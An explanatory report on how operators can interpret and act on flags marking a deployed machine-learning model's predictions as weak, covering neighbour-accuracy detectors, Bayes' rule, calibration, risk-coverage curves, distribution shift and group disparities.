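# What to do when a deployed model's prediction is flagged as weak

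## A model on a live stream, and how its inputs are sorted into strong and weak

A deployed machine-learning model receives inputs one after another and returns a prediction for each, such as the species in a forest-camera photograph, the steering angle for a frame of road, or the total on a scanned invoice. Some predictions are wrong, and they usually look just like the right ones. Many operators therefore run a second mechanism beside the model that attaches a flag to each prediction as it comes out. In the simplest case, the mechanism flags a prediction as weak if it rates it as less reliable, and as strong otherwise. Either kind of prediction may be right or wrong.

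Researchers study these mechanisms under several names, including failure prediction, misclassification detection and runtime monitoring. Some are meant to detect errors, and others to detect inputs for which a small change would alter the model's prediction, whether or not the current prediction is correct. A user who does not know which of the two a flag indicates will have trouble deciding how to respond.

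### The setting

The person who has to act on a flag often had no part in building the model. A hospital might buy a model, or a conservation group might download one, and its users may see little beyond the inputs and outputs. Before release, testers can count a model's mistakes because they have a set of inputs with known answers. On a live stream, the correct answers, or true labels, arrive late or not at all, or the operator's own corrective action removes them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring deployed models, 15 of which report this problem. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because a model predicts default will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

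So the user has the input, the prediction and the flag, and must decide now whether to use the prediction or question it, while more inputs keep arriving.

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) describes a customer who runs a pre-trained neural network in real time on a constant flow of inputs and wants to know whether to trust each output. The networks in its experiments were small even for 2020, and better models have long since replaced them. The paper still matters as history because it set out the distinction between strong and weak inputs and introduced two detectors to tell them apart. It does not cover what the user should do once an input is flagged as weak, which is where the practical difficulty starts.

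### Neighbours and neighbour accuracy

Researchers at the time mostly reported a network's robustness as one number for a whole test set. Zhong and colleagues likened this to estimating how buggy a program is without locating the bugs. They instead judged robustness for each input, using altered copies of that input.

A neighbour of an image is a slightly altered copy, rotated by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to three pixels (about a tenth of the image's width) horizontally and vertically. A picture of a bird still shows a bird after these changes, so the copy keeps the original's label. Neighbour accuracy is the share of images, counting the original and its neighbours, that the network classifies correctly.

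If the network correctly classifies an image and four of its five neighbours, neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or about 83%. If it misclassifies the image and four of the neighbours, neighbour accuracy is 1/6, or about 17%. Zhong and colleagues called an input strong if its neighbour accuracy was above a cutoff and weak if it was below. They used two cutoffs, 0.75 and 0.50. At either one, the image with 5/6 is strong and the image with 1/6 is weak.

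An input can be weak even when the model classifies it correctly. In the paper's opening illustration, a network classified a photograph of a bird correctly but classified three rotated copies as an airplane, a cat and a dog. Neighbour accuracy for that photograph was 0.49. The same network classified another bird correctly in every rotation.

Weak inputs were common. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 42% of the test images fell below the 0.75 cutoff and 20% fell below 0.50. The three networks classified between 89% and 91% of the unaltered test images correctly, so they must have classified most of the weak images correctly. Weakness seemed to depend partly on the image itself. For 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy changed by less than 0.2 from one network to another. In the study's two other image sets, the figure was 76% for clothing and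 81% for house numbers.

### A measure that needs no labels

Computing neighbour accuracy requires the true label, which a live user doesn't have. Zhong and colleagues found two signs of weakness that a user can observe without the label.

Inside the network, weak inputs sit near the border where the network's answer changes. A neural network processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a long list of numbers, the feature vector, from which the last layer computes a score for each class. One measure of closeness to the border is the distance from an image's feature vector to the centre of its own class, divided by the distance to the centre of the nearest other class. A ratio near 1 means the image is about midway between the two classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, with the cutoff at 0.50, the ratio averaged 0.955 for weak images and 0.584 for strong ones.

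The other trace lies in the outputs. When the network misclassifies the copies of a weak image, it tends to scatter them over several classes rather than send them all to one. To measure the scatter they borrowed the Simpson index from ecology, where it describes how evenly individuals divide among species. It is the sum of the squared class shares:

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²

Here k is the number of classes, and each p is the share of the images that the network assigns to that class. Suppose there are five images, an original and four neighbours. If the network assigns two to class A and three to class B, then λ = (2/5)² + (3/5)² = 0.52. If it assigns two to A, two to B and one to C, then λ = (2/5)² + (2/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.36. More scatter gives a lower λ, and complete agreement gives 1. The fragile bird had a λ of 0.36.

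Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation between λ and neighbour accuracy ranged from 0.853 to 0.984. These figures exclude images with perfect neighbour accuracy; including them would have raised the correlations.

### The two detectors

The white-box detector, DeepRobust-W, works from the feature vector, so its user needs access to the inside of the network. To build it, its makers generate neighbours for every training image (50 each in most of their experiments) and run them all through the network. Because training images have labels, they can compute each image's neighbour accuracy and mark it strong or weak. They then train a second, much simpler network to predict that mark from the feature vector alone. On the live stream, the main network processes each new input once, and the detector uses the resulting feature vector to predict whether the input is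 strong or weak.

A user can trade missed weak inputs against false alarms by changing how many weak examples the detector is trained on. On CIFAR-10, at the 0.50 cutoff, training on more weak examples raised the share of weak images found from 52% to 70%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 66% to 54%.

The black-box detector, DeepRobust-B, needs no training and no access to the model's internals. It makes 15 randomly altered copies of the incoming image, runs the model on each, and computes λ from the predictions. It labels the input strong if λ is above a threshold and weak otherwise. The number 15 comes from a trial in which the correlation between λ and neighbour accuracy passed 0.8 at about 15 copies and then rose only slowly. Making and classifying the copies took 0.465 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, with images in batches of 100.

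Setting the threshold requires some labelled data. The user computes neighbour accuracy and λ for a set of images with known answers, and uses the highest λ among the weak ones as the threshold. But if the network misclassifies every copy of an image in the same way, that image has a neighbour accuracy of 0 and a λ of 1. A single such image in the labelled set would put the threshold at 1, and every input on the stream would count as weak. The rule works only if the set contains no such images or the user removes them.

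### How well they worked

Zhong and colleagues scored both detectors by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are weak. Recall is the share of weak inputs that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious cases. On one CIFAR-10 network, the white-box detector flagged 4,608 of 10,000 test images, and 3,844 of those were weak, so precision was 83%. F1 was 79%, and recall works out to about 75%.

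| Detector and task | Average F1, cutoff 0.75 | Average F1, cutoff 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, image classification | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Black-box, image classification | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| White-box, steering angle | 58.2% | 47.9% |

For comparison with these averages, flagging the same number of images at random gives an average F1 of about 47% at the 0.75 cutoff, because so many images are weak. On the clothing images, well over half of which were weak, random flagging scored between 64% and 73%. The white-box detector's best result, 91.4%, comes from that dataset, and the corresponding random score is 65.7%.

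The steering test used three driving models and frames from a simulator, with artificial rain and fog in place of rotation. Because a steering angle is a number, an altered frame counted as correct if the predicted angle stayed within a set tolerance. Results ranged from 41.7% to 78.9% across the models. On the worst of the three, 547 of 1,102 flags, about half, fell on frames that were not weak even by the detector's own standard.

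The black-box detector could not be used in the driving test. Its designers thought a moving car had no time to try variations of each frame. A more basic problem is that two predicted angles are almost never exactly equal, so λ has the same value for every frame.

### What the scores leave open

None of these figures gives the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. The detectors are designed to find weak inputs, which are defined by neighbour accuracy. Suppose again that an image has five neighbours. If the network misclassifies the original but classifies all five neighbours correctly, neighbour accuracy is 5/6 and the input counts as strong, although the user receives a wrong prediction. If the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies two neighbours, neighbour accuracy is 4/6 and the input counts as weak, although the prediction is correct.

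The choice of target also explains why flagging by confidence score, the usual alternative, did so badly in this study. A confidence score accompanies each prediction and is meant to rise with the chance that the prediction is correct. For a classifier, it is commonly the probability the network assigns to its top class. Zhong and colleagues flagged the images with low confidence and got an F1 of only 10% to 44% at the 0.75 cutoff. Precision was very good, but the method missed the many images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence but whose neighbours it got wrong. A user who is worried about errors would not need those images flagged.

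The black-box detector's 96.5% should be read cautiously for a different reason. The detector rotates and shifts the input within the same ranges that define the neighbours, then measures how far the answers agree. Its target is the share of correct answers over copies of the same kind, so the score mainly shows that 15 unlabelled copies can stand in for a larger, labelled set. This is a useful engineering result, but it is not independent evidence that the flag picks out predictions a user should doubt. Testing with rotations of up to 30 degrees is also of little use if the trouble on a user's stream is glare or a new type of camera. The study acknowledges that it did not test brightness, snow or many other variations.

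Zhong and colleagues suggest that users can place more trust in the prediction on a strong input. On a weak one, the user "may want to be more cautious" and "conduct additional inspections". They do not name the inspections, say who should carry them out, or estimate how long they would take. No users took part in the experiments. The white-box detector is also designed for users who have all of the network's training data, which few people who buy or download a finished model have.

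### Later work on non-robust inputs

Sampling 15 or 50 copies of an input can miss the one that changes the prediction, while a formal verifier covers every possible copy within a given distance. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed using verification on live inputs. The method computes each input's robustness radius, the largest distance within which no change to the input alters the predicted class. Correctly classified inputs had much larger radii than misclassified ones, so a small radius can flag likely errors as well as fragility. On a network for handwritten digits, one threshold rejected 75% of the misclassified ordinary images, 3% of the correctly classified ones, and every image from two strong adversarial attacks, which make tiny deliberate changes to an image to force a mistake. These percentages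 come from 100 images of each kind. On a weaker network, with 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the radii of correctly classified images and of images from a simpler attack were almost indistinguishable.

The obstacle is that exact checks are slow. An exact check took Liu and colleagues 11 seconds on a network of about 100 neurons, and finding one radius takes eight or nine such checks, or roughly a minute and a half per image. Their approximate checks took under a second, and they used those for everything larger. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the computation needed for a complete check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose behaviour is not fixed across the region under test. Progress on exact radii has been modest. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports a 1.3-fold speedup on 1,000 images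 from the same set of handwritten digits. For language models, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) replaces the exact check with an estimate of the probability that a random small perturbation leaves the output unchanged. This is similar to neighbour accuracy, but with the model's own answer in place of the true label.

Another method takes less computation because it uses scores the model has already computed. A classifier's logits are its class scores before it turns them into probabilities, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examines when this gap can replace the robustness radius. The condition is margin consistency, which means that whenever one input is closer than another to a change of class, it also has the smaller logit margin. The paper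 proves that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for every chosen distance to have a logit-margin threshold that perfectly separates the robust inputs from the non-robust ones.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. To measure how well the margin still works, Ngnawé and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, most of the networks they examined reached between 0.93 and 0.97 with a single ordinary pass. Two reached only 0.67 and 0.83, which a user could not have known without measuring it. All of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks. In an ordinary network, nearly every input lies close to a change of class in this worst-case sense, so a fragility flag would mark almost everything.

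*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works without artificial copies. It stores the inputs and outputs of the live stream and raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles an old one but received a markedly different output. Because it treats the model as a black box, the model's size hardly matters. It handled networks of more than 350 million parameters, taking from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. With each alarm, the user receives a witness set, the list of all similar past inputs that conflict with the new one, which is more informative than a "weak" label alone. However, the monitor misses a mistake if the stream has no similar input to compare it with. After an alarm, the paper proposes that human experts examine the witness set and take measures if needed.

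*Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) covers tables of data, where each input is a row of fields. The method blanks out groups of fields one after another and records how soon the prediction changes, which suits a lender whose income data may arrive late or stale. It is meant to find high-confidence predictions that rest on very little evidence. When 20% of cases could be reviewed, its ranking found 88.9% of these brittle predictions, while confidence and a related score found between 31.8% and 37.4%. "Brittle" again means that the prediction changes under further artificial damage to the data, not that it is wrong.

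Confidence does much worse in that comparison, as it did in 2020, but it does better when the target is errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, scored each prediction by how steady its label and confidence remained across six mildly altered copies of the image, with changes such as a two-degree rotation or slight blur. On undamaged images, this score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.819, averaged over four convolutional networks on four datasets. Confidence, here the probability of the top class, reached 0.876 and was ahead in all 16 combinations, while the copies made the procedure 8 to 15 times slower. The share of copies that kept their label, which is the part of the score closest to a neighbour check, reached 0.700 by itself and fell to 0.508, close to chance, among predictions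 with a confidence of at least 0.90.

They also offer a reason, and it is a simple one. For a copy to receive a different class, some rival's logit must catch up with the winner's. The winner can fall and the rival can rise, and together these two movements cannot exceed √2 times the overall size of the shift in the logits. So a change of label requires

logit margin ≤ √2 × size of the logit shift

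A changed label is therefore mostly a sign of a small margin, which the original output already showed. Copies could still add information if wrong predictions moved further than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh measured this and found that the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

Their alterations were far gentler than rotations of up to 30 degrees, so this is not a direct test of the 2020 detectors. It does suggest that users looking for errors on ordinary inputs should start with the confidence score. Altered copies were worth the extra computation when something had corrupted the confidence score itself. Under a mild adversarial attack, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Consistency also helped on noisy images, but that gain did not extend to unfamiliar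 kinds of damage.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, the same convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of the images correctly, yet on average they kept their original answer on more than 91% of the altered copies. Many of the wrong predictions stayed the same on every copy. Agreement among the copies still weakly predicted correctness on these scans, with an AUROC of 0.616, but it cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. The black-box detector of 2020 looks only at agreement, so it would tend to classify such a prediction as strong.

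### From the flag to an action

Detection has advanced considerably since 2020, but descriptions of what "additional inspections" involve are still not much more specific. In the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

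When weak predictions are flagged, the user has five options. They can withhold the prediction and have a person decide the case instead. They can show the prediction with a warning and have somebody inspect it alongside the input. They can have machines check the case first, for example by querying the model again on altered copies of the input, and send a person only the cases that remain doubtful. Where nobody could check in time, as in a moving car, the system can take a simpler, safer action that its designers chose in advance. Because strong predictions may also be wrong, the user can check some of the unflagged ones too.

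## How far a flag should change trust in a prediction

Before choosing among these options, the user needs to know how likely a flagged prediction is to be wrong. Besides the flag itself, this depends on how often the model errs and how many correct predictions the flag marks by mistake.

### Bayes' rule applied to a flag

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a day and gets 95% of them right. Its flag marks 70% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. The day's predictions then divide as follows:

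| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked weak | 350 | 950 | 1,300 | 27% |
| Marked strong | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 | 1.7% |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

Without the flag, a user should be 95% confident in any one prediction. A weak mark should lower that to 73%, and a strong mark should raise it to 98.3%. Most weak predictions are therefore still correct, and a user who discarded all 1,300 of them would lose 950 correct answers to remove 350 errors.

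Bayes' rule gives the same result for any flag, and it is simplest to use with odds:

odds of error after the mark = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a mark is the share of errors that receive it divided by the share of correct predictions that receive it. For a weak mark, the ratio is 0.70/0.10, or 7, so the odds of error rise from 1:19 to 7:19, a probability of 7/26, or 27%. For a strong mark, the ratio is 0.30/0.90, or one third, so the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:57, a probability of 1.7%.

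How far to trust a prediction flagged as weak depends on both the flag's likelihood ratio and the starting odds, which vary with the model and the data it receives.

| Model accuracy | Errors caught | Correct predictions marked | Weak marks per 10,000 | Wrong among weak | Wrong among strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 10% | 1,300 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 70% | 10% | 1,060 | 6.6% | 0.3% |
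| 80% | 70% | 10% | 2,200 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 95% | 40% | 20% | 2,100 | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 70% | 2% | 540 | 65% | 1.6% |

If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 7, meaning it marks wrong predictions as weak seven times as often as correct ones, a weak prediction is more likely wrong than right only when the model errs on more than one input in eight. For a model that is 99% accurate, about 93 of every 100 weak marks are false alarms, even though the flag's likelihood ratio is the same. Reducing the share of correct predictions marked weak from 10% to 2% improves the reliability of a weak mark far more than that of a strong one.

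A medical study shows how much the base rate can matter. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system that looks at an ultrasound image of a thyroid nodule and either recommends a needle biopsy, suggests doing without one, or refers the image to a radiologist. In their main dataset, 71% of all images and about 95% of those recommended for biopsy were malignant. They then varied the share of malignant images while keeping the system's behaviour on malignant and benign images fixed. At 70% malignant, 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be right, but at 5% malignant only 29% would be. In both cases, the recommendation multiplies the odds of malignancy by its likelihood ratio, which is a little under 8. The recommendation flags disease rather than error, but the same arithmetic applies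 to a flag for error.

Users rarely know their flag's likelihood ratio, but they can estimate the error rate among flagged predictions by finding the true answers for a random sample and counting the errors. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 27% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### A ceiling for weak inputs

For the same reason, a user can learn only a limited amount about errors from the detectors of Zhong and colleagues. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 4,200 were weak at the 0.75 cutoff, and the networks misclassified about 1,000 in their unaltered form. Even if every misclassified image were weak, only about a quarter of the weak images would be misclassified. At the 0.50 cutoff, where 2,000 images are weak, at most about half would be. Zhong and colleagues do not give these maximums, which this report derives from the published figures.

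At the 0.75 cutoff, a detector that flagged every weak image and no others would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.8. The ratio is lower if some errors fall on strong images.

An ordinary confidence score does better on the same test images. The network trained in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) misclassified 708 of the 10,000 images. Among the 1,000 images with the lowest top-class probability, 425 were errors. Flagging those 1,000 images would catch 60% of the errors and mark 6% of the correct predictions, a likelihood ratio of nearly 10.

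### What different flags measure

The model already produces a top-class probability with each prediction. Entropy is a similar measure that uses the probabilities of all the classes, and it is highest when they are equal. In Gogulapati's experiment, the two measures ranked the test images in almost exactly the same order.

Disagreement within an ensemble needs several models. The developer trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and compares the answers. A common measure, which Sadib and colleagues used, is mutual information:

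disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one network's probability that the nodule is malignant, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is its entropy. If two networks both give a probability of 50%, each prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the two are identical, so the disagreement is 0. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.49, out of a possible 0.69.

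Distance from the training data is calculated without the class probabilities. Gogulapati averaged the feature vectors of correctly classified images in each class, then measured how far each new image was from the average for its predicted class. More elaborate versions account for how the feature vectors in each class are spread, or measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) groups uncertainty scores for language models by what they require. The least demanding use the probabilities from a single run, such as the probability of the chosen answer. Others sample several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree. A probe, which is a small separate model that predicts errors from the language model's internal activations, needs access to those activations and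 a set of questions with known answers.

### Ambiguous inputs, unfamiliar inputs and fragile predictions

An input is ambiguous if it does not contain enough information to settle the answer. In Gogulapati's test, which used pictures only 32 pixels across, the two most common mistakes were classifying dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66). The usual sign of ambiguity is a low top-class probability. Asking a person to look at the same tiny picture may not help much, but a second photograph or another medical test might.

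An unfamiliar input differs from the training data. It may be clear to a person, and the model may give its prediction a high probability. Measures of distance from the training data and of ensemble disagreement are meant to find such inputs. The inspector should ask what has changed, such as the camera, the hospital or the kind of document, and whether the right answer is among the model's classes. Checking other recent inputs also helps, since a new camera will affect more than one.

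A prediction is fragile if a small change to the input would alter it. The natural way to check such a prediction is to obtain a better version of the same input, such as a straighter scan or the next frame of video. Kalita and Singh describe an easy way to rule out some fragility in advance. The user alters each of a set of unlabelled images in several mild ways, records how far the logits move, and uses the largest movements to set a threshold on the logit margin. For a new image from the same source, the chance that it clears the threshold but changes class under one of those alterations is below a level the user chose. This bound held in all 84 of their runs, but it covers only stability, so a prediction that clears the threshold can still be wrong.

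These properties can overlap in one input, but a score that detects one of them may be useless for detecting another. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) ranked scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs by how reproducible their verdicts were when the reference data changed. Ranking the same scores by how well they found the classifier's errors almost reversed the order. A user who buys a flag described only as measuring "uncertainty" should ask which property it was tested on.

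### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 80% are correct. With such a score, a user could decide how much to trust each prediction, instead of having one figure for all weak predictions and another for all strong ones. Raw scores are often too high. On 1,000 images that Gogulapati had kept out of training, the network gave its top class an average probability of 98.1% but was right on 92.4% of the images.

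The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on labelled data.

A well-calibrated score can still rank predictions poorly. Eusebi and colleagues point out that giving every prediction a score equal to the model's overall accuracy yields a calibration error of zero but doesn't help anyone choose which predictions to review. In a milder case, Gogulapati found that adding distance to a combination of top-class probability and entropy lowered the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.019 but also lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 0.924 to 0.881.

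*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why recalibration does so little to improve a flag. If recalibration raises or lowers scores without changing their order, the least trusted 10% of predictions stay the same. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but in tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration and left the ranking about as good as before. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most. A user who has to decide which cases to review should therefore ask for evidence of how well the scores rank predictions, and should ask about calibration if the score will appear as a percentage.

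### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows what a ranking is worth in use. The tester sorts predictions from most to least trusted, accepts the top part and counts the errors in it. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / all accepted predictions

The curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the 10,000-input example, accepting every prediction gives 100% coverage and 5% risk, while accepting only the strong ones gives 87% coverage and 1.7% risk. A random flag would leave the risk at 5% at any cutoff. A perfect ranking would put all 500 errors last, so the risk would be zero up to 95% coverage.

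Gogulapati's counts show how three real scores compare on the 10,000 test images. The combined score mixes top-class probability, entropy and distance.

| Errors among accepted images | 50% coverage | 70% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| Combined score | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

The combined score looks as good as top-class probability at 90% coverage, but at 50% it lets through four times as many errors. A user who wants a very safe set of predictions would therefore be better off with the simpler top-class probability.

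The network was 92.9% accurate, so with a perfect ranking none of its errors would be in the table. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into five parts. Some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible rule would get them wrong. The model may be too weak for the task, or the score may rank errors ahead of correct predictions. The test set may be too small to locate the curve precisely. The last part covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Only the ranking mistakes are a fault of the score itself, so replacing the flag can close only part of the gap.

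To choose a cutoff, the user needs labelled examples and a margin for sampling error. Gogulapati looked for cutoffs that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with 95% confidence across all the rules tried. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy score accepted 846 with 15 errors, a rate of 1.8%, and the upper bound on the true rate was 4.0%. On the test set, this cutoff accepted 85% of the images, and 2.1% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, the method had to be stricter and accepted 71%. The distance and combined scores could not meet the target with so few labels. These results come from one network trained once on clean images, so small differences between scores mean little.

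### Which scores rank errors best

On ordinary images, few scores find errors better than top-class probability and closely related scores. In Gogulapati's test, top-class probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance. In Kalita and Singh's comparison, the logit margin (0.874) and entropy (0.870) were almost level with top-class probability, while two scores that use the raw size of the logits reached 0.804 and 0.784.

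Averaging several predictions can improve on this. Kalita and Singh averaged the confidence of 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, which raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Averaging made no difference in a second group of 13 networks.

Ensembles show a similar pattern. Sadib and colleagues trained five networks in each of five rounds on 5,000 thyroid images and chose disagreement among the networks as their main reason for referring an image to a radiologist. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages (lower is better), was 4.5% for disagreement and 3.1% for the top-class probability of the averaged prediction. An ensemble's average seems to be a better guide to errors than its disagreement, perhaps because an ambiguous image can leave all the networks equally unsure. The choice of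 score mattered less in the full triage system. Radiologists would have reviewed 31% of the images under one score and 32% under the other, and the system suggested no biopsy for 0.39% and 0.14% of malignant images, respectively.

On harder tasks, predictions that pass the check can still often be wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks to detect findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and measured how well several scores separated true findings from false ones. The best score in most tests was the margin, the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 in those tests. On X-rays from Vietnam, 57% of one network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered that to 42%, which is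 a useful reduction but still far from safe.

Language models are the main exception to the rule that the score that takes the least compute is good enough. Eusebi and colleagues tested nine open models, all weaker than today's best, on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared the probability of the chosen answer with a probe that tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. The probe had the lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve in 41 of 45 comparisons. In reading comprehension the two were nearly equal, and the probe reduced the area by at most 0.8 percentage points. On questions about document summaries, it reduced the area by 10 to 21 points, including a drop from 42% to 21% for one model with 8 billion parameters. But the probe was trained on thousands of questions of the same type with known answers, and the study did not cover open-ended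 text.

### Old thresholds on new data

A cutoff chosen last year at one site may not fit this year's inputs at another. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them, without changes, to X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network still ranked cases well at Stanford, where its average AUROC for the eight shared findings was 0.824, compared with 0.857 at the original hospital. But with the same thresholds, it detected 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital and only 0.8% at Stanford. Those thresholds determine what the model reports, but a flag that depends on a fixed confidence cutoff can fail in the same way. If all the scores fall together, their order stays the same, but the cutoff no longer separates the same cases.

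A more elaborate flag can perform worse than a simpler one at a new hospital. The researchers also measured how concentrated a heat map of the network's attention was on the chest, and added this to an error detector based on confidence. At the original hospital, findings with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated maps were less likely to be wrong, and the added signal lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023.

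Sadib and colleagues froze their whole system and applied it to 614 thyroid images from a different dataset. Under the policy described above, the share sent for review rose from 31% to 63%, so the flag did respond to the change. But the predictions not sent for review were also worse. Among those recommending biopsy, the share that were malignant fell from 95% to 62%. Only 38% of images in the new dataset were malignant, compared with 71% before, and by Bayes' rule that alone would have lowered the share to about 83%. The rest of the fall occurred because the system was worse at telling malignant from benign, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, down from nearly 8.

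How a user can respond depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied this with a software assistant that received some requests it could not handle. When such requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of predictions accepted under the old cutoff fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 94%, but coverage fell to 46%. It is worse when the right answers change but the inputs look the same, because no measure of unfamiliarity can detect that. With a 5% change of this kind, fresh labels restored precision to 91% but cut coverage roughly in half. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system accepted no predictions. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

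Rabanser and Papernot also found that selective prediction became unreliable at separating easy inputs from hard ones as conditions moved away from training. The accuracy of accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve when CIFAR-10 images were more heavily damaged and when tissue slides came from another hospital.

Two models can perform identically on old data and differently on new data. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this using two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature. If that feature is always zero in the test data, the models make identical predictions, with the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. On a later stream where the feature is active, one model can fail while the other does not. The proof does not show how often real models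 differ in this way, but it means that a user cannot take a flag's past record as a guarantee. The paper also reports that error fell by 28% when the system used a monitor that needed only unlabelled inputs to decide when to abstain.

A sudden rise in predictions flagged as weak is a warning that users can detect without labels. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Users need a new sample with true answers to check whether the 27% figure still holds for flagged predictions.

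### Differences between groups

An average can hide large differences between kinds of input. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily inputs come from a group on which the model is only 70% accurate, and the flag catches 40% of the errors there while marking 20% of the correct predictions. Of the group's 370 strong predictions, 90 are wrong, so a strong mark justifies only 76% trust for this group, compared with 98.3% overall. Those 90 errors are more than half of the 150 unflagged errors across all inputs, though the group makes up only 5% of the inputs, and the overall figures would not show this.

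In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text in which a model could learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and many patients with fluid already had a chest tube or another device. A model that learns to look for the device misses fluid in patients without one, who may not have been treated yet.

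On all five datasets, accepting only the more confident predictions raised the average accuracy. On pairs of sentences, accepting only the most confident half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On photographs of faces, where the task was to classify hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as fewer predictions were accepted, because the model was confident even when the shortcut misled it. In that group, a wrong prediction was less likely than a right one to be marked weak (a likelihood ratio below 1), so by Bayes' rule a strong mark should have lowered the user's trust.

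The networks in that study are old, but the mechanism does not depend on their age. As a remedy, Jones and colleagues also tried training the model for similar accuracy in every group before adding any flag, and abstention then improved accuracy in all the groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which many datasets lack.

Later work has found the problem in some settings but not others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can widen existing gaps because uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain income predictions improved accuracy, but false negative rates still differed by as much as 40 percentage points between groups, with white men and Black women at the two extremes.

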